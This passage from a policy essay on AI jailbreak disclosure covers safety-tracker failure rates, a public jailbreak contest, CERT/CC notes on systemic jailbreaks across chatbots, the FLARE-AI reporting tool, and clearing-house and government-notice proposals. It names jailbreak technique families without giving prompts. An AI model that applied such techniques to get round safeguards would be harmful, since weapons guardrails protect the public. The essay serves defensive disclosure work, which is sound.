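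By early December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker showed low failure rates for the newest models. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the chemical weapons guardrails and a 2.9% chance of breaking the biological weapons ones. For the company's GPT-6.2 Sol, the chances were 2.3% and 3.3%. These are chances of getting one forbidden answer, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's times for universal jailbreaks. They also understate what a persistent attacker could do, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the chemical and biological guardrails weaken under sustained pressure.

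Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Of these attempts, 2.8% succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Skill and persistence must explain some of this, and so must reuse, because someone who finds a working technique can apply it repeatedly. The average rate of 2.8% therefore doesn't describe the typical contestant, who failed every time, or the people a vendor should worry about most.

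Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia. Its figures let readers compare many models under the same conditions, which vendors' own reports rarely allow, but they don't show how low a failure rate should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is still no agreed way to judge whether a vendor's biological safeguards are effective.

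### Fixes for open-weight models

Nearly all of these repairs depend on the vendor running the model on its own computers. When Anthropic retrained its classifier for Fable 5, every user got the new version at once, including attackers. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep the flawed copy and use it to harm others. Ordinary software has a similar problem, but customers who don't install patches mostly endanger themselves.

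A person who controls the weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the external classifiers and train the refusals out of the model. According to the summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and he reports much less progress in protecting them. The developer therefore has to build in most of the protection before release, for example by using "unlearning" methods that try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. If someone later finds a way to restore that knowledge, the developer can't recall the copies.

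Fixes can still help honest businesses that run open-weight models. A company that uses one for customer service wants the model to resist attacks, and can install an improved version or add its own classifier. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that such companies need to know the model behaves reasonably by default. These companies can also undo a fix that blocks too much, which customers of a hosted model can't do.

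Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a closed model is useful. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in capability in 2025. If that gap still holds, a fix that keeps a dangerous capability away from attackers may give defenders less than a year before a downloadable model offers something similar. Defenders could use that time to find and patch the software flaws that the closed model can already detect, provided the updated classifier doesn't block their requests.

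## Findings that affect several companies

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may lose the right to warn the others. Suppose her technique works on models from four companies, and she submits it to the first company's private bounty program, whose NDA forbids her to tell anyone else. The first company fixes its model in three weeks. The other three don't know their models are vulnerable, and anyone who discovers the same technique can use it on them. If she breaks the agreement and publishes, attackers can use the technique on those models the same day.

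She could avoid this by telling all four companies before she signs anything. But each has its own form or mailbox, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. She also can't count on the first company to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly share the flaw.

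### CERT/CC's two notes

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long brokered the disclosure of software flaws, has already handled a case much like hers. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, reported by different people, that worked on competing chatbots with almost the same wording. One used a fictional setting and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The other affected seven of them.

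CERT/CC told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note doesn't explain the difference. It names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft, so it's unclear whether CERT/CC told the company.

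So competitors can get private warnings about the same jailbreak before it is published, and no single company controls the publication. The repairs are much less well documented. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it published a statement only from DeepSeek and recorded that it had received none from the other six companies. Those companies may have responded another way, but a customer couldn't tell from CERT/CC's note which services had a fix.

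DeepSeek called the first technique a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability. Its entry reads "not affected", although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability can therefore make even a list of affected products unreliable.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) described the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but said their presence in so many systems increased the risk. It also accepts findings about a single product. In January 2025, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) used the term "jailbreak vulnerability", so someone who finds a jailbreak probably doesn't have to persuade CERT/CC staff that jailbreaks are a security matter.

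### One report for many recipients

Many people who find jailbreaks don't know that CERT/CC is an option. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of such coordinators than software security experts were. On 1 July 2026 they released a demo of FLARE-AI, a reporting tool meant to solve this by sending one report to several organisations.

The idea came partly from a 2024 workshop that also led to a paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the participants wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing flaw information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.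 Most forms asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box, though developers said they also needed to know the model's version and how the person had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the person to the authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a person can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

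The researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would enter those models into FLARE-AI, which would suggest sending the report to their developers, as well as to coordinators and incident databases. She would choose who gets the report, or download it and send it herself. If she chose CERT/CC, its staff would review the finding with a specialist AI team at Carnegie Mellon and, if they thought disclosure was warranted, arrange it with the affected companies.

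At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't grade reports, set embargoes or pay anyone, and it can't release researchers from NDAs they have already signed. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Sharing between companies

Companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had previously helped notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

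The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows the six members to use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards. This presumably rules out using a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch.

This agreement could partly solve the researcher's problem. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid her to disclose a jailbreak but let the company share what she submits, so Anthropic could warn five other developers about it. Members had shared repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum hasn't said how many they shared or how quickly the recipients acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much companies use the agreement.

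The Forum's sharing also leaves out companies that aren't members. Five of the eight services in CERT/CC's note belong to Forum members, but DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot don't. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Even so, an outside researcher has no way to check whether her report reached any company besides the one she told.

### An independent clearing house

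Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party organisation that would accept reports throughout the year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports with one rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and ask specialists to verify dangerous answers. It would send each report to every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. The finder could then publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating companies.

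With a clearing house, the researcher would deal with one organisation instead of four companies. A single grader would see that all four models had failed, so each company would find it harder to dismiss the jailbreak as harmless on the grounds that its competitors' models give the same answers. The clearing house would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each repair took.

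If the four companies split a bounty of $50,000, the most OpenAI offers for a biology jailbreak, each would pay $12,500. If one refused, the others would each pay about $16,700, and the fourth would get the warning for free. The clearing house could withhold the warning from that company, but this would mainly endanger the people an attacker might harm. It would do better to warn every company and publish the names of those that don't contribute.

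### Notice to governments

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes giving much of this work to two US government bodies, CAISI and the NSA. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. They would also share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. Both have the expertise, but researchers might then face a government veto over publication instead of a company's.

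It is also unclear how this would work if one of the four companies were foreign. An intelligence agency might prefer not to warn a Chinese developer about a jailbreak of its model. But CERT/CC, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors, notified DeepSeek and OpenAI on the same day.

The US government has a new clearing house, but it deals mainly with software vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury to create it. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), its job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, validate them and help distribute patches. AI models can now find such flaws faster than people can fix them. These tasks would cover a bug found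 by a jailbroken model, but they don't clearly cover the jailbreak itself.

The White House launched the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, in July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. It coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

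Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearing house, to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response to jailbreaks, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks, though it hasn't defined "significant". The promise to notify is a voluntary commitment, and the June order doesn't make it a legal duty. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the order's system for reviewing new models before release is also voluntary, and that officials can't use the order to require approval.

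Laws on incident reporting may not cover a jailbreak that nobody has misused. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. An attack on a hospital with ransomware written using the four-company jailbreak would clearly count. The researcher's own tests might count, but only because they broke the developers' policies. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act concerns incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a US state law may require a jailbreak to be reported, depending on how it defines an incident and whether the duty has taken effect.

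The Forum wants governments to keep mandatory incident reports separate from voluntary warnings. It argues that companies would share less if sharing a jailbreak with a competitor triggered a duty to report it.

The table compares the arrangements that cover jailbreaks. The last two are only proposals.

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who grades it | Who gets a warning | When the finding can become public | Who pays the finder |
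|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC | CERT/CC, in general terms | Affected vendors | After an embargo | Nobody |
| FLARE-AI | Organisations the finder chooses | Each recipient | The same organisations | When the finder decides, subject to recipients' terms | Nobody |
| Forum agreement | Member companies | Member companies | Other members | No procedure for outside finders | Nobody |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | The clearing house | The clearing house, with specialists | All affected companies and relevant government bodies | After a limited embargo | Participating companies |
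| CNAS's government process | CAISI and the NSA | CAISI and the NSA | Other parts of the US government | When officials authorise it | No bounty proposed |

### What to publish after a fix

Once all four companies have repaired their models, the researcher can safely disclose that the jailbreak existed. Customers need to know this, and it gives attackers almost no help. After repairing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic described the effect of the Amazon technique, the share of attempts its new classifier blocked and the false alarms the classifier caused, but didn't print the prompts. This is a good example of what to include, though outsiders couldn't check the figures.

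It is mostly safe to publish how many companies a jailbreak affected and which kinds of harm it unlocked. But naming a company whose fix has failed helps attackers find a model that is still vulnerable. CERT/CC named all the affected services, though its public record didn't show which ones had fixed the problem. An independent tester should retest the technique on each model before anyone publishes the companies' names.

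How long each company took to fix its model is perhaps the most useful detail for the public, and it barely helps an attacker. The researcher should give both the date each company received the report and the date its fix passed the test. Otherwise, a company that received the report a month after the others would look slow. A longer repair may also mean that a company took more care to avoid blocking legitimate requests.

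The researcher can usually name the broad family of technique publicly, unless the name alone gives away the method. The exact combination of steps would be more useful to other developers, but they can get it privately.

The exact prompts should usually stay private for longer, because the fixes may be partial. But vendors need the prompts to train classifiers, and other researchers need them to check the finding, so a clearing house could release them to people it has vetted.

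Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a weapon, should never become public. A fix stops the model from producing new instructions, but anyone who reads the old ones can still use them. The researcher can instead publish a harmless sample or a specialist's statement that the answer was accurate.

If one of the four models is open-weight, its developer can't recall old copies, so it is harder to say when the jailbreak has been fixed. An embargo that lasted until every vulnerable copy disappeared would never end. The researcher should therefore be able to announce the finding after a set period, but hold back the prompts while old copies could still do serious harm.

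### The case against a central system

A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, including some unfixed ones. One theft could expose all four companies in the example. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger, and FLARE-AI by default keeps no copy of the reports it creates. An independent grader can't avoid the problem so easily, because it has to see the prompts and answers to judge how serious they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to host shared datasets for training classifiers.

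The clearing house could reduce the risk of theft by deleting dangerous answers after grading them and keeping reports of unfixed jailbreaks on computers with no internet connection. It would still add another target, probably a more valuable one, but the risk exists without it because vendors, 0DIN and the Forum's members already hold collections of jailbreaks.

Another objection is that fixes may not hold after publication. If each of the four fixes had a 90% chance of holding for three months, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 66% (0.9⁴). One variation of the jailbreak might defeat several fixes together, so the real figure would probably be between 66% and 90%. A publication date that suits the best-protected company could therefore expose the least protected. The clearing house could test variants of the jailbreak before allowing publication,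 and postpone the technical details if too many still worked.

If companies don't take part, a shared system would be much weaker but could still be useful. CERT/CC's experience shows that a broker can warn companies and publish a note even when most of them make no public statement. The broker can't make them pay a bounty, confirm a fix or give testers an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Companies that join would also have to change their NDAs, or the NDAs in their own bounty programmes would keep the best findings out of the shared system. Longpre and colleagues expect larger organisations to find it easier than small developers to connect their systems to a tool like FLARE-AI.

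The most difficult objection concerns governments, which under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would learn about an unfixed jailbreak in four major models on the same day as the companies. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a company might reasonably fear losing a product if it joined the system. The Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect to be penalised for it.

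But keeping officials out would also have drawbacks. CNAS points out that when a jailbreak gives more people new attack capabilities, the government can help protect likely targets, which the model's developer usually can't do. It wants the official response to match the severity of the finding, from an ordinary patch to identity checks and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. CNAS concedes that a standing process wouldn't make the decision for the government, so companies would still need a clearer promise. Officials could promise to wait for the technical assessment and give companies a stated time to make repairs, unless attackers were already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm.

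A jailbreak that works on four companies' models also makes a shutdown less useful. If officials ordered only one company to withdraw its model, attackers could use the same technique on the other three companies' models. An order against all four would prevent that, but it would take the models away from far more legitimate users than the Fable 5 order did.
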